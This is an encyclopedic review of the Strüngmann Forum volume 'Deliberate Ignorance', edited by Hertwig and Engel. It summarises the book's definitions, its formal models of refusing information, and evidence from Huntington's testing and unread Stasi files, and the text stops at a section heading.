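# "Deliberate Ignorance: Choosing Not to Know", the Strüngmann Forum volume edited by Ralph Hertwig and Christoph Engel

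## How the book was made and what it means by deliberate ignorance

Deliberate ignorance is the choice not to find out, or not to use, something one could know. For example, a patient might not collect a test result, or a reader might ask friends not to reveal how a novel ends. *Deliberate Ignorance: Choosing Not to Know*, edited by Ralph Hertwig and Christoph Engel, collects 17 chapters about such choices. Its 42 contributors, who include psychologists, economists, lawyers and historians, ask why people refuse information and when they are right to do so. MIT Press dated the book 2020 but put it on sale in March 2021.

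### From an article to a forum

Hertwig, a psychologist, and Engel, a legal scholar, both direct Max Planck institutes in Germany. They first set out the idea in a journal article, *Homo Ignorans* (2016). According to the Max Planck Society's *Deliberate ignorance*, the article opens with James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA. Watson had his genome sequenced in 2007 and decided not to learn whether he carried a particular genetic risk factor for Alzheimer's disease. In an interview, the Max Planck Society's *Deliberate ignorance can be understood as a cultural skill*, Hertwig said the subject fascinated him because it contradicts a deep-rooted intuition that people are unreservedly curious.

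In 2017 Hertwig and Engel took the topic to the Ernst Strüngmann Forum, a Frankfurt institution that brings together researchers from different disciplines to discuss an open problem. Gordon Brown, Simon Gächter and Richard McElreath joined them on a committee that chose the participants, drew up four themes and invited background papers to give everyone some common material in advance. The meeting ran from 17 to 22 March 2019. Each of four working groups had a rapporteur, who drafted a report during the week and finished it over the following months, while the background papers were peer reviewed and revised.

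The organisers wanted diverging opinions, because disagreement shows where knowledge is lacking. "Consensus was never the goal," they write in the preface. This matters when citing the book, because each chapter gives only its writers' views, the group reports summarize discussions, and the contributors do not even agree on what the title means.

The Ernst Strüngmann Forum's programme, *Deliberate Ignorance*, gave each group its questions and set four practical cases as starting points: predictive genetic testing, truth and reconciliation, selection procedures that counteract bias, and negotiation. The book opens with an introductory part and ends with the editors' reflections. The chapters in between are arranged by group as follows.

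- Introductory part: a lightly adapted version of the 2016 article (Chapter 1); Ellerbrock and Hertwig on societies in transition (2); Auster and Dana on negotiation (3); MacCoun on blinding (4).
- Group 1, mapping. What belongs under the concept, and what do its forms have in common? The group report by Schwartz and others (5); Schooler, *How Forgetting Aids Homo Ignorans* (6); Lewandowsky, *Willful Construction of Ignorance* (7).
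- Group 2, modelling. Which formal models can produce a preference for not knowing? Brown and Walasek's review of models (8); Hilbe and Schmid on how ignorance evolves in strategic interaction (9); the group report, Trimmer, McElreath and colleagues (2021), *The Zoo of Models of Deliberate Ignorance* (10).
- Group 3, norms. When is it legitimate to ignore available information? Bierbrauer on welfare economics (11); Berkman on the right not to know (12); Kornhauser, *Reflections on Deliberate Ignorance* (13); the group report by Krueger and others (14).
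- Group 4, institutions. How can law, organizations and technology protect or prevent ignorance? The group report by Teichman and others (15); Zamir and Yair on legal doctrine (16).
- Closing reflections by Engel and Hertwig (17).

### The definition and the six functions

Hertwig and Engel define deliberate ignorance as a conscious choice, by one person or a group, "not to seek or use information". They are most interested in cases where the information is very easy to get and could bring a large benefit.

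Those two conditions make deliberate ignorance puzzling. In standard economics a fact has value because it may lead to a better decision. Someone who learns it and finds it useless can carry on as before, so free information should never leave her worse off. It is easy to explain why people skip facts that are trivial or hard to get. But when a fact is both useful and easy to get, refusing it looks like either a mistake or a sign that the standard account has left something out. The forum's organisers suggested one possible omission in the programme, which is that people often cannot act as if they had never received the information. Another is that ignorance can give a person an advantage over others.

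Chapter 1 sorts the cases by what ignorance does for whoever chooses it, and arrives at six functions.

1. Regulating emotion and avoiding regret. An employee who never asks what her colleagues earn spares herself envy.
2. Preserving suspense and surprise. A football fan avoids the score until she has watched the recording.
3. Improving performance. Hills (2022), in *The calculus of ignorance*, a review essay on the book, illustrates this with the *Star Wars* pilot Han Solo, who does not want to hear the odds.
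4. Strategy, which has four subtypes. A negotiator cannot leak what she does not know (bargaining). A dieter stays away from the dessert menu (self-discipline). A shopper does not look into how a factory made his shirt (escaping responsibility), and a manager does not ask where a client's money comes from (avoiding legal liability).
5. Impartiality and fairness. An examiner marks scripts without seeing the names.
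6. Managing information. Hills leaves many of his university's policies and guidelines unread, since reading them all would leave him no time for his job.

The classification describes what deliberate ignorance is useful for, not why a person chooses it. The shopper might be avoiding guilt or might find supply chains boring, and an observer would see the same behaviour either way. One choice can also serve several functions. Watson's refusal could have protected both his mood and his work. Hertwig and Engel built the list from examples, so it may be incomplete.

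### Three attempts to fix the boundary

Before the meeting, the organisers asked the first working group whether deliberate ignorance requires a person to know for certain that she is missing something, or whether a suspicion is enough. They also asked whether paying no attention or forgetting counts. They acknowledged that a psychologist who studies emotion and a lawyer who advises on liability might need to draw the boundaries differently.

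Schwartz's group defines deliberate ignorance as an intentional choice to create a short- or long-term barrier to information for the person or collective that makes the choice. The definition appears in the abstract of the group's report, which the Ernst Strüngmann Forum has put online. It covers destroying information one already has, so someone who burns a box of old letters is choosing ignorance, as is someone who never opens them. It excludes withholding information from other people.

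Kornhauser is mainly interested in how many ways deliberate ignorance could be defined. He points out that ignorance can mean that a person lacks knowledge, or that she has it and sets it aside, as a juror must do after hearing inadmissible testimony. He calls this second case weak disregard. In strong disregard, she assumes the opposite of what she knows, as a physicist does when she models a ball rolling down a slope as if friction did not exist.

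The word "deliberate" is just as imprecise. A person can choose not to know something, or choose something else and remain ignorant as a result. A student who fills her timetable with psychology, economics and political science never learns physics. A driver who relies on her phone for directions slowly loses the ability to navigate without intending to.

Kornhauser gets six definitions by combining three increasingly wide readings of "ignorance" with a narrow and a wide reading of "deliberate". The narrowest is an intentional lack of knowledge. The widest also includes both forms of disregard and the student's ignorance of physics. He places Hertwig and Engel at the narrow end, but observes that their performance and fairness functions require weak disregard and that their collective examples also require the indirect kind of choice. The first objection is a little harsh, since the words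 "or use" in their definition already cover the juror, but the second is harder to answer.

He also questions the focus on information that takes little money or effort to get. If the aim is to find out when ignorance is rational, he argues, the inquiry should also cover information that is expensive or hard to get, even if the answer there is easy. He thinks ordinary language cannot settle these questions, because it is not clear that people have an everyday concept of deliberate ignorance. For him, the right definition is the one most useful for the question being studied.

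A person can be deliberately ignorant of something without knowing what it is, as long as she suspects there is something to find out. Kornhauser's example is Columbus, who presumably had no belief about the lands he was going to run into. If Columbus had refused to sail west because he didn't want to learn whether the sea was empty, he would have been deliberately ignorant even of a geography he had never imagined.

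Deliberate ignorance is harder to identify in groups. Suppose a sales manager sends fraudulent figures to the finance chief, who puts them in a report, and the chief executive repeats them in public. Whether the company knew depends on whose knowledge one attributes to it. Kornhauser considers the idea that a group knows something only if its members also know that the others know it. On that view, a government that controls social media could keep a population collectively ignorant of a discontent that every citizen privately feels. The example also exposes a difficulty for the barrier definition, because whether the case qualifies depends on what "the state" means. If it means all the citizens, the state is blinding itself and the case qualifies, but if it means the government, one party is blinding another and the case does not.

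Kornhauser is interested in definitions partly because he worries that deliberate ignorance is irrational. The usual rules of good reasoning seem to forbid throwing relevant evidence away, but he replies that ignorance can also protect reasoning from interference. He adapts the story of Odysseus, who can sail home by a safe route or by one that passes the Sirens. Odysseus would most like to hear the song and get home, would settle for getting home without hearing it, and least wants to hear it and drown. But once he hears the song, he will prefer the rocks. If he foresees this, he takes the safe route, and if he doesn't, he dies. Tying himself to the mast would remove the option of steering toward the rocks. Putting wax in his ears would remove the information that would change his mind, though he would also miss the song. The wax protects an earlier, better-considered preference from a later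 one, and anyone whose theory of rational choice rules it out would have to explain why the same theory allows the rope.

In the closing chapter, Engel and Hertwig accept that the concept will keep a fuzzy periphery around its hard core. They do exclude heuristics, the simple rules of thumb for deciding from a few cues. Kornhauser had asked whether such rules count. He discusses one called take-the-best, in which a person compares two options on the most important criterion and looks at the next only if they tie. She leaves most of what she knows unused, but she need never have decided to be ignorant of any of it. Excluding heuristics makes sense for that reason, although it narrows the performance function, where Kornhauser had thought take-the-best might belong.

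Engel and Hertwig also reject the older label "information avoidance", which they regard as loaded. "Avoidance" does suggest fear or evasion, and neither describes the examiner who marks papers without seeing names. Later researchers have not all adopted "deliberate ignorance", even at Hertwig's own institute, where Kirfel works. In *A Framework for Blaming Willful Ignorance*, Kirfel, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2025) review how people assign blame and define willful ignorance as "the deliberate avoidance of knowledge". A word that implies fault is arguably right for a study of blame, which supports Kornhauser's view that the definition should depend on the question being studied.

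### Can forgetting do the same work?

The organisers had asked whether forgetting counts as deliberate ignorance. Schooler asks whether memory, by losing information, can achieve what people achieve by refusing to learn it. He uses ACT-R, a computer model of human cognition. Each memory has a probability P of being relevant, a gain G if it is, and a retrieval cost C. The model searches memories in order of PG − C and stops when PG falls below C. A memory's activation, which stands in for P, rises with frequent use and falls with time since the last use.

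In Schooler's worked example, a person guesses which of two South African cities is larger. Under the recognition heuristic, if she recognizes only one, she picks it. The heuristic doesn't help if she recognizes both. In one year she comes across Cape Town 127 times, Durban 90 times and the much smaller Tembisa 4 times. With no forgetting, activation is the natural logarithm of these counts, which gives 4.8, 4.5 and 1.4. If recognition requires an activation of 1.5, she recognizes only the two big cities, and the heuristic correctly ranks both above Tembisa. After a second year like the first, Tembisa has 8 mentions and an activation of 2.1, so she recognizes all three names and can only guess. With forgetting, at a decay rate of 0.2 and 90 days after the last mention, Tembisa's activation drops to 1.2, so she no longer recognizes it and the heuristic works again.

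Schooler chose the threshold and the decay rate for convenience, so the example shows only that forgetting can help. Nobody in it decides to forget Tembisa, so the ignorance is useful but not deliberate under any of the definitions above.

It is harder to tell whether forgetting a painful memory is deliberate. Schooler recalls botching a flute solo at a school rehearsal. Embarrassment might lower the gain G from retrieving that memory, and for something truly terrible G could turn negative, so the model would tend not to retrieve it at all. This would be a mechanism for repression, and he believes he is the first to propose it within ACT-R. He leaves open whether anyone could control G on purpose. Other techniques are plainly deliberate. He could stay away from the old gymnasium, or practise connecting the teacher with happier memories until those come to mind first. Both would be barriers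 in the sense that Schwartz's group had in mind.

Forgetting can also be strategic. In his 2017 confirmation hearings, Jeff Sessions, the future US attorney general, said he could not recall 47 matters. Whether or not he had forgotten, each of these answers closed off further questions. Someone who has truly forgotten has an easier task than someone who pretends, because she does not have to keep a true and a false story apart.

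Still, Schooler concludes that people remember too well to rely on forgetting. Those who learn that they carry the gene for Tay–Sachs, a fatal inherited disease, are unlikely to forget it, so the safest way to stay ignorant of something is never to learn it.

### Ignorance that other people construct

Lewandowsky tests the boundary of deliberate ignorance with ignorance that political leaders create in the public. He compares two cases, the first of which is the campaign for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The American and British governments assembled dossiers and cited intelligence to support their claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The campaign was deceptive, but it concerned a single reality that an inspection could check, and in September 2004 an official American report concluded that there had been no such weapons. President Bush accepted this conclusion, but in surveys as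 late as 2014, up to half of American respondents believed that the weapons had been found.

Lewandowsky thinks Donald Trump's false claims are of another kind. *The Washington Post* had counted more than 10,000 by May 2019, many of them very easy to disprove. Lewandowsky focuses on how Trump's circle answered challenges. An adviser spoke of "alternative facts" about the size of the inauguration crowd, and a lawyer said that "truth isn't truth". Lewandowsky takes such replies as a denial that there is any shared reality to be right or wrong about, which he considers more dangerous than ordinary deception because democracy depends on some knowledge that all sides accept.

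The step from these remarks to a theory of truth is the weakest in the chapter. A spokeswoman may say "alternative facts" because she has no better reply. When Trump announced six new steel plants that did not exist, he was making a claim that is true or false in the ordinary sense. The effect on the audience is also uncertain. In an experiment that Lewandowsky cites, Schaffner and Luks showed people photographs of the Obama and Trump inaugurations and asked which crowd was larger. Among Trump supporters, 26% of the highly educated chose wrongly, against 11% of the less educated. Schaffner and Luks suspect that respondents gave the wrong answer on purpose to show support, which would mean they were not ignorant.

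Neither campaign is deliberate ignorance by the standard of Schwartz's group, because the people who chose it were not the people it left uninformed. Lewandowsky accepts this distinction and calls the manufacture of ignorance in others by its established name, agnotology. He discusses the two together because he thinks deliberate ignorance can be a defence against manufactured ignorance. When hackers leaked emails from Emmanuel Macron's campaign in 2017, the French press covered the hack but not the contents of the emails. American media were less successful at ignoring Trump's tweets. Lewandowsky and two co-workers found that heavier coverage of the Mueller investigation into Russian interference led Trump to tweet more about unrelated topics, after which the coverage shrank. Even so, Lewandowsky calls the evidence on deliberate ignorance as a defence ambivalent. The approach is also risky,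 because people need some idea of which sources are worthless before they can safely ignore them.

### A reviewer's addition

Hills praises the book as thoughtful and sophisticated, and he likes that its contributors look for reasons behind ignorance instead of adding to the list of human irrationalities. He is a psychologist at the University of Warwick, in the same department as Brown, who sat on the forum's committee, so he has a fairly close connection to the project. He also overstates one result, writing that more than half of the US population came to believe that weapons had been found in Iraq, when Lewandowsky gives half as the highest survey figure.

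His most useful contribution is to identify a further function of deliberate ignorance, which he finds throughout the book although the taxonomy does not list it. What people know and do not know signals which group they belong to. Knowing gun death statistics or country music can mark someone within seconds as "one of them", and in some company this affects her well-being sooner than the subject itself does.

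The idea fits some of Lewandowsky's material better than his own account does. Someone who picks the wrong photograph to show support is displaying loyalty, which requires no theory of truth. It is less clear whether the function belongs on Hertwig and Engel's list. Most people who know nothing about country music never chose not to know about it, yet their ignorance still reveals something about who they are. It would count as deliberate only if they maintained it because of how it looks to others. Hills offers no test for distinguishing this deliberate ignorance from the ordinary kind.

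## Why someone would refuse free information: the book's models

Suppose a man has a one-in-ten chance of having HIV. If he has it, treatment would leave him 30 units of well-being better off. He takes medicine only if a test shows he needs it, so the test gains him 0.1 × 30 = 3 units on average. If no treatment existed, the result wouldn't change what he did, and the test would be worth zero.

In standard economics it cannot be worth less than zero, since he can always carry on as before. Written out:

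value of information = Σ p(θ) · max u(s, θ) − max Σ p(θ) · u(s, θ)

Here θ is a possible state of the world, p(θ) is its probability and u(s, θ) is the utility of action s in that state. Each "max" picks the best action. An informed person can choose a different action for each state, while an uninformed person must choose one action for all of them. The informed person can always choose that same action in every state, so he never does worse. An unreliable test may mislead him on a given day, but it won't leave him worse off on average, provided he knows how often it errs.

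The proof assumes an unusual person, who cares about what happens to him but not about what he believes. He can completely disregard a fact he has learned, and nobody else can see what he knows. Trimmer and colleagues review models that drop these assumptions. If beliefs themselves please or hurt him, he may not want to know. If he cannot help using a fact, it may make his decisions worse. If other people can see what he knows, they may treat him differently.

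### What a person gains by not knowing

A model of deliberate ignorance has to specify what a person gains by refusing information. Brown and Walasek's *Models of Deliberate Ignorance in Individual Choice* identifies three such gains in the literature: more pleasant beliefs, more consistent beliefs, and better decisions.

The most common explanation is that people want to keep pleasant beliefs. In Botond Kőszegi's model, a patient weighs the better treatment that a diagnosis would allow against the misery of knowing. In other models, timing also matters. George Loewenstein found that people would pay more for a kiss in three days than for one right away, and by the same logic someone might leave a lottery ticket unscratched to enjoy a week of hope. In Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero's regret model, people avoid the worst feeling that an answer could bring, so they might not ask when they will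 die in case it is soon.

Consistency covers a person's view of herself as well as her opinions. Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole assume that people infer what they value from how they have behaved. Someone who believes votes or organs should never be sold may then refuse even to think about an offer, because considering it would be evidence that she would sell for the right amount. Juan Carrillo's model, which fits this class a little awkwardly, is about self-control. A person avoids finding out how enjoyable cocaine is because she expects that she would try it now, plan to stop later and then not stop. Brown and Walasek point out that consistency doesn't closely match any of Hertwig and Engel's six functions, while few models address fairness, which is one of the six.

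The models of decision quality seem at first to contradict the standard result. One of their examples is collider bias, which can arise when two things both influence a third. Suppose an economist wants to know how much education raises wages, and that education and wages both make people more likely to take up skydiving. Skydivers with little education will then tend to have high wages, because people with little education and low wages are less likely to skydive. If she controls for skydiving, this pattern biases her estimate, and collecting more data will not help.

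But she doesn't need to be ignorant of the hobbies, because she could look at them and leave them out of the calculation. She also needs some knowledge of what causes hobbies to see that she should omit them. Overfitting, in which a model with too many details fits the past well and predicts the future badly, can likewise be avoided by leaving known details out of the model. Trimmer's group accept that well-handled data do no harm. Ignorance becomes worthwhile only for someone who cannot stop herself from using what she knows, such as an examiner who has seen the name on a script and cannot keep it from affecting the mark.

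### Choosing what to believe about Huntington's disease

Huntington's disease is an inherited and incurable brain disease. Anyone with an affected parent has a 50% chance of carrying the mutation, and a blood test can show whether they do. Estimates of how many people at high risk take the test range from 3% to 25%. The clinical primer *Huntington's disease* (2024) reports that under 20% request it and attributes this mainly to the lack of a treatment that changes the course of the disease.

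The lack of a treatment cannot be the whole explanation. In the standard account, a test that leads to no treatment is still worth a little, since a result helps with plans about money and children. People should therefore be indifferent to it or slightly in favor, not opposed. In a large study, people who had chosen not to learn their status gave two main reasons, according to Georgetown University Medical Center: there was no effective treatment, and they could not undo the knowledge once they had it. The standard proof assumes that the second problem does not arise.

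Economists have modelled the refusal in two ways, which differ in what an untested person is free to believe. In Bayesian models her belief has to match the probabilities, so it is 50% before the test and either 0% or 100% afterwards. Leaving aside any practical use of the result, she refuses only if living with a 50% belief feels better than living with the two certainties does on average.

In the optimism model of Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker, a person can choose what to believe about her risk of disease only while she is untested. She can believe the risk is 0% and live without dread, but she may then plan for a future she will not have. When the model is applied to HIV, an untested man can believe he is healthy, which spares him anxiety but leaves any infection untreated, or he can believe in just enough risk to make him seek treatment. If he is anxious enough, he refuses the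 test. The psychology is awkward, because he must in some sense know the true odds to decide whether to deceive himself about them.

Some behavioural evidence favours optimism. The economist Emily Oster, whose work CNN (2016) describes, found that people who have not taken the Huntington's test live as if they did not have the disease. They get more education and job training than people who know they carry the mutation, and they are more likely to marry and have children. We might expect someone who believed her risk was 50% to behave somewhere between people who know they carry the mutation and people without it. But she might also decide that a degree is worth having at even odds, so behaviour alone does not show what she believes.

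### When an HIV test is worth refusing

Golman and Loewenstein's information-gap model takes a middle course. A person cannot choose his beliefs, but how much a belief hurts depends on how much attention he pays to it, and news attracts attention. He refuses an HIV test if

p(treated value − untreated value) + wH(p) < (w⁺ − w)(−p·v)

- p is the probability that he has HIV.
- The treated and untreated values are the material worth of his life with HIV, with and without medicine. Their difference is the treatment gain.
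- w is the attention he pays to the question now, and w⁺ is the attention he would pay after a positive result.
- H(p) is the entropy of his belief, a measure of his uncertainty. It is zero when he is sure and highest at even odds.
- v is how it feels to think that he has HIV. It is negative. Not having HIV counts as zero, both materially and emotionally.

The left side is the sum of the test's benefits, better treatment and the relief of knowing. The right side is the extra pain the test would be expected to cause. He already worries about HIV with attention w and belief p, and the test would replace this with a probability p of being certain he has it and giving it attention w⁺. If his attention stayed the same, the two would hurt equally on average and the right side would be zero. All the extra pain therefore comes from a positive result being harder to put out of his mind.

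For the man in the opening example, p is 0.1 and the treatment gain is 30. Let w be 1 and w⁺ be 3. H(0.1) is about 0.325, so the left side is 3 + 0.325 = 3.325. If v is −10, the right side is 2 × 0.1 × 10 = 2, and he takes the test. If v is −20, the right side is 4, and he refuses. The two sides are equal when v is about −16.6.

The model also predicts what could change his mind. Suppose v is −20 and a friend's diagnosis doubles his current attention to 2, while w⁺ stays at 3. The left side rises to 3.65 and the right side falls to 2, so he goes for the test, because he is already thinking about HIV and has less peace to lose. Removing the treatment has the opposite effect. With w back at 1, the left side is only 0.325, and he refuses even when v is −10. (In the full model attention also depends on the stakes and on how surprising the news is, so w and w⁺ would not stay fixed while v changed.)

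Survey figures fit the role of treatment reasonably well. The Max Planck Society's *One in three people avoid information about their own health* reports a later research synthesis in which 40% of participants avoided or were likely to avoid information about Huntington's disease, compared with 32% for HIV and 24% for diabetes. These diseases differ in how frightening they are as well as in how treatable they are, so the ranking cannot separate the effect of v from that of the treatment gain.

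### Bad news is hard to predict

When the man decides, v is only a forecast, and Schwartz's group warns in Chapter 5 that people mispredict how bad news will feel. If he expects −20 and the reality would be −10, his refusal is a mistake by his own standards. Brown and Walasek suggest that such mistakes can arise because someone considering a gene test may vividly picture the moment in the doctor's chair and give little thought to the years afterwards, when she will have had time to adapt. Few models treat finding out separately from knowing afterwards.

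In *The Psychological Consequences of Predictive Testing for Huntington's Disease* (1992), Wiggins, Whyte, Huggins and colleagues followed people for a year after testing. Those who learned that their risk was lower felt less distress than before, and those who learned that it was higher were not significantly worse on any measure. After twelve months, both groups were less depressed and had higher well-being than people whose estimated risk had not changed.

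Hills contrasts this with the low uptake and writes that most people who get an answer, good or bad, are happier than those who remain uncertain. The study doesn't fully support that claim. It compared group averages, and part of the difference arose because well-being had fallen in the group without news. People who receive a result have also usually asked for one, so their scores are weak evidence of how the majority who decline would have coped.

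Longer studies are less reassuring. Timman's doctoral thesis at Leiden includes a study of people seven to ten years after the test, and its title describes the adverse effects as "underestimated". The review *Psychosocial Impacts of Huntington's Disease on Individuals, Relatives and Family Systems* (2025) reports that certainty can help people plan, but testing may also increase hopelessness or suicidal thoughts, and partners suffer too. A synthesis of eight studies, described in NR Times' *Study sheds light on emotional toll of genetic testing for Huntington's* (2026), found that people felt fear and anticipatory grief before the test, and that many felt a renewed sense of agency afterwards. Many people who refuse the test probably underestimate how well they would cope, but some are right to expect that they would cope badly.

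### The envelope game

None of this depends on an audience, but in Hilbe and Schmid's four-stage envelope game, a player gains from ignorance only because someone else can see it. Similarly, a friend who agrees to help move a sofa before asking how heavy it is seems more dependable than one who asks first.

1. Chance sets player 1's cost of cooperating. It is high (c_H) with probability p and otherwise low (c_L). An envelope holds the answer.
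2. Player 1 opens the envelope or leaves it closed, and player 2 sees which.
3. Player 2 stays or walks away. If she walks away, both get nothing.
4. If she stayed, player 1 cooperates or defects. Cooperation gives him b₁ minus the cost and gives her b₂. Defection gives him d₁ and her d₂.

Let b₁ = 5, d₁ = 1, c_L = 1, c_H = 6, b₂ = 2 and d₂ = −4, and let both costs be equally likely. If player 1 looks and finds the low cost, he cooperates, because cooperating earns him 4 and defecting earns him 1. If he finds the high cost, he defects, because cooperating would earn him −1. Player 2 can work this out. If she stays with a player who has looked, she has an even chance of getting 2 or −4, an average of −1, so she leaves and he earns 0.

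If he leaves the envelope closed, he expects cooperation to cost 3.5, leaving him 1.5. That beats the 1 he would get by defecting, so he cooperates whatever the envelope contains. She can therefore safely stay, which earns her 2.

Ignorance pays in this way when

b₂/(b₂ − d₂) < p < (b₁ − d₁ − c_L)/(c_H − c_L),

which here means when p is between 1/3 and 0.6. Below 1/3, high costs are so rare that player 2 stays even with someone who has looked, so he may as well look. Above 0.6, blind cooperation is too expensive, and she cannot trust him whether he looks or not.

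If player 1 could open the envelope in secret, he would do better still. She would stay, he would cooperate only when the cost was low, and he would earn an average of 2.5. The standard result therefore holds for private information. His ignorance helps him because she can verify it. Looking and then telling her the cost would not work either. With these numbers he earns 1 from defecting if she stays and 0 if she leaves, so he would always announce a low cost, and she would have no reason to believe him.

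Players don't have to reason this out for cooperation without looking to emerge. It can also arise in Hilbe and Schmid's simulated populations, where higher-earning strategies spread. Another version has two types of player 1: favorable players, who usually face low costs, and unfavorable players, who more often face high ones. For some payoffs, favorable players leave the envelope closed while unfavorable players open it. Committing blindly has a lower expected cost for favorable players, so ignorance becomes a costly signal of their type, as risk-taking is thought to signal strength in some animals. Trimmer's group concede that biological examples of the basic game are hard to think of.

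They do see a fundamental difference between this kind of ignorance and the examiner's. A mind that misuses a fact could in principle evolve a way to keep that fact separate, and would then benefit from knowing it. Such an improvement would not remove the advantage of being visibly ignorant.

### Ignorance at the negotiating table

Auster and Dana give three reasons why a negotiator might prefer not to know something. She might leak it, she might learn how badly a deal would hurt the other side and feel bound to ask for less, or the information might bias her judgment. Only the first reason depends on the other side noticing anything.

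Dana and his co-workers tested the moral reason in a 2007 experiment. Participants could take either 6 units or 5 for themselves, and could find out for free whether taking 6 would leave a stranger with 5 or with 1. Only 56% chose to find out. The experiment isolates the moral motive because the stranger had no say and so could not bargain.

Negotiators can also share an interest in ignorance. Trimmer and colleagues imagine two countries that have agreed to intervene in a war if they find evidence of chemical weapons. The payoffs, which leave out the people under attack, are 30 for each country if both intervene and 50 if both stay out. Neither country has any reason to look for the evidence, because not looking lets both stay out.

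### What the modelers still wanted

The group found very few models of how deliberate ignorance spreads through a population, so it built a minimal one. Its example is the files that the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, kept on citizens, who can now ask to read their own. In the model, people sometimes consider opening their file, and before deciding they meet someone at random. They open the file 60% of the time if that person has not yet considered the question, 55% if the person has read their own file, and 30% if the person has refused. In each period, newcomers replace a small share of the population.

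With the group's illustrative rates, the population settles at about 46% who have refused, 37% who have read their file and 17% who have not yet considered it. If advice made no difference and everyone who considered the choice had a 60% chance of opening their file, 50% would have read it and 33% would have refused. So social influence can turn a minority choice into the most common one. But the equations would work equally well for a fashion or a rumour, and the percentages that represent the psychology are assumptions.

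The modelers did not find a single framework for all deliberate ignorance, perhaps because the same choice can have several explanations, as in some of their own cases. They cite research showing that most urologists do not know the benefits and harms of PSA screening, a blood test for prostate cancer, although the evidence is easy to find. Ignorance may protect these doctors from lawsuits. An American physician, Daniel Merenstein, explained the evidence to a patient, who declined the test, later developed advanced cancer and successfully sued. Ignorance may also protect their self-image, since in Germany the test and its consequences bring in about a quarter of an average urologist's earnings. A doctor who raised the evidence with colleagues might also get a reputation as a troublemaker. Each explanation calls for a different model, but all of them predict that doctors will not look up the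 evidence.

Nobody knew whether equally unpleasant feelings of fear, sadness and disgust lead to the same pattern of refusal. Brown and Walasek also wanted more attention to what people already believe before they decide whether to look. Those beliefs matter in practice for new medical forecasts. In *Developing prognostic models that predict onset and progression rates* (2026), genetic-counselling professionals discuss telling carriers of Huntington's and similar diseases when their symptoms are likely to begin. Several thought that uncertainty leaves carriers room for hope, and one described a forecast of early symptoms, coming after a positive gene test, as a "double hammer blow". A carrier who has tested positive knows she has the mutation, but she can still believe that the disease will come late until she asks for a forecast.

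## What the evidence shows: Stasi files, blind selection and avoided responsibility

The forum's modellers had to invent the rates at which East Germans open their Stasi files. The historian Dagmar Ellerbrock and Ralph Hertwig studied why so many people don't open theirs. Their chapter contains only first results, but they have since finished the study.

### The files and the politics of memory

The Stasi tapped phones, planted bugs and tracked East Germans. By 1989 it had about 91,000 full-time employees and some 200,000 unofficial collaborators, who might include a colleague, a friend or a sister. As the state collapsed, the Stasi shredded boxes of files. Civil rights activists wanted to open the remaining files, but several prominent West German politicians did not. In December 1991 the parliament of reunified Germany gave people the right to apply to see their own files.

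Ellerbrock and Hertwig contrast this decision with a much older policy of forgetting, drawing on the historian Christian Meier. Two days after Caesar's assassination, Cicero called for everlasting oblivion, and the Peace of Westphalia, which ended the Thirty Years' War, opened with a commitment to forgive and forget. The reasoning was that a full account of who had done what would keep the conflict going. Forgetting meant that the people in power chose not to investigate, apart from making an example of a few leaders.

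According to the chapter, twentieth-century Germany never completely followed the modern view that a society must know its crimes to avoid repeating them. In the decades after 1945 the country largely wanted to forget its responsibility for the Holocaust, and a culture of remembrance developed only from the late 1960s. In 1985 President Richard von Weizsäcker warned against refusing to remember Nazi inhumanity, and the debate that followed showed how divided the public still was. Until recently, this culture of remembrance left out Germany's colonial genocide.

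Ellerbrock and Hertwig claim that this kind of ignorance can hold a society together while perpetrators, followers and victims still have to work side by side, but that it can also erode trust, because nobody knows what a neighbour or a minister did. The chapter's sources include the case of Lothar de Maizière, East Germany's last prime minister, who resigned from the federal cabinet in 1990 over alleged Stasi contacts that he denied.

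Both effects are plausible, but the history of one country cannot show how large either was. West Germany's years of silence were also years of rapid economic growth, which probably contributed a good deal to social peace independently. The claim that official remembrance can coexist with private refusal is better supported, because researchers can count the refusals.

*Why people choose deliberate ignorance in times of societal transformation* (Hertwig and Ellerbrock, 2022) reports a representative survey of 2,317 former East Germans who were at least 25 when the Berlin Wall fell. Of these, 973 thought that the Stasi might have kept a file on them, but only 277 of them had applied to see it. Scaled up to the adult population, the 973 represent about 5.25 million people with some reason to apply. By the end of 2020 the archive had received 2.17 million applications, about 408,000 of them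 from West Germany. The survey and the archive agree reasonably well, since 28% of 5.25 million is about 1.5 million and the archive counted nearly 1.8 million applications from the East. Most people who suspected that they had a file therefore seem not to have asked for it, although not all of them will have made a deliberate choice.

### Why people left their files closed

For the main study, Hertwig and Ellerbrock appealed for volunteers in newspapers and on the radio. They accepted only people who thought the Stasi had kept a file on them and had never applied to see it. Of these, 134, with a median age of 65, took a survey that listed 15 possible reasons for not applying. The list was based on public figures' statements, an audience discussion at a Dresden museum and five pilot interviews. Another 22 volunteers gave life-history interviews, which lasted about two hours on average.

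The most common reason, which 78% chose, was that the information no longer mattered to their lives. Other reasons were the possibility of discovering that colleagues (58%) or friends and family (55%) had been informants, and the fear of no longer being able to trust people (44%). About 40% mentioned the paperwork, 39% expected to learn nothing new and 29% doubted that the files were accurate. Only 8% wanted to avoid a reminder of their own shameful behaviour.

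Of the 105 people who said the information was irrelevant, only one gave no other reason, and 73 also worried that someone close to them had been an informant. Most of these choices therefore need more explanation than a decision to skip useless information would. One interviewee used the words "relevance" or "relevant" 21 times while explaining that the knowledge could haunt a person for life. By irrelevant he meant that the file could not change the past. Another blamed the bureaucracy, but he had filled in the forms more than once without sending them. He suspected his former partner and said, almost immediately after mentioning the forms, that he did not want to read who had betrayed him.

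Others refused to read their files for political reasons. One loyal citizen of East Germany would not "beg" the reunified state for a file that he considered his. Roland Jahn, a persecuted dissident who later headed the archive, instead saw reading his file as a political act. He learned from it that a tutor's report had led to his expulsion from university and that his own lawyer had been an informant.

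The interviews also bear on the book's models. In nearly 1,000 pages of transcript, nobody mentions a numerical probability. None of those who suspected someone considered that the file might clear that person. This fits the regret model, in which people try to avoid the worst feeling an answer could bring. Social influence had a large effect in the modellers' simulation but was a less common reason for not reading the files. About 15% said that most people around them had not read their files either, and 22% knew someone who regretted reading. People may underestimate how far they follow others.

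Hertwig and Ellerbrock conclude that their participants put harmony before justice, partly because no interviewee brought up accountability, punishment or apology. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the interviewers asked why people had not read their files, and justice is a reason to read one. The study also has no comparison group of readers, and none of its interviewees reported imprisonment or physical abuse, which might make people want to learn the names in their files. Volunteers who answer a newspaper appeal have probably thought about their refusal more than people who never got round to applying. The percentages therefore describe 134 people and should not be generalized to East Germans as a whole.

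### Blinding the judges

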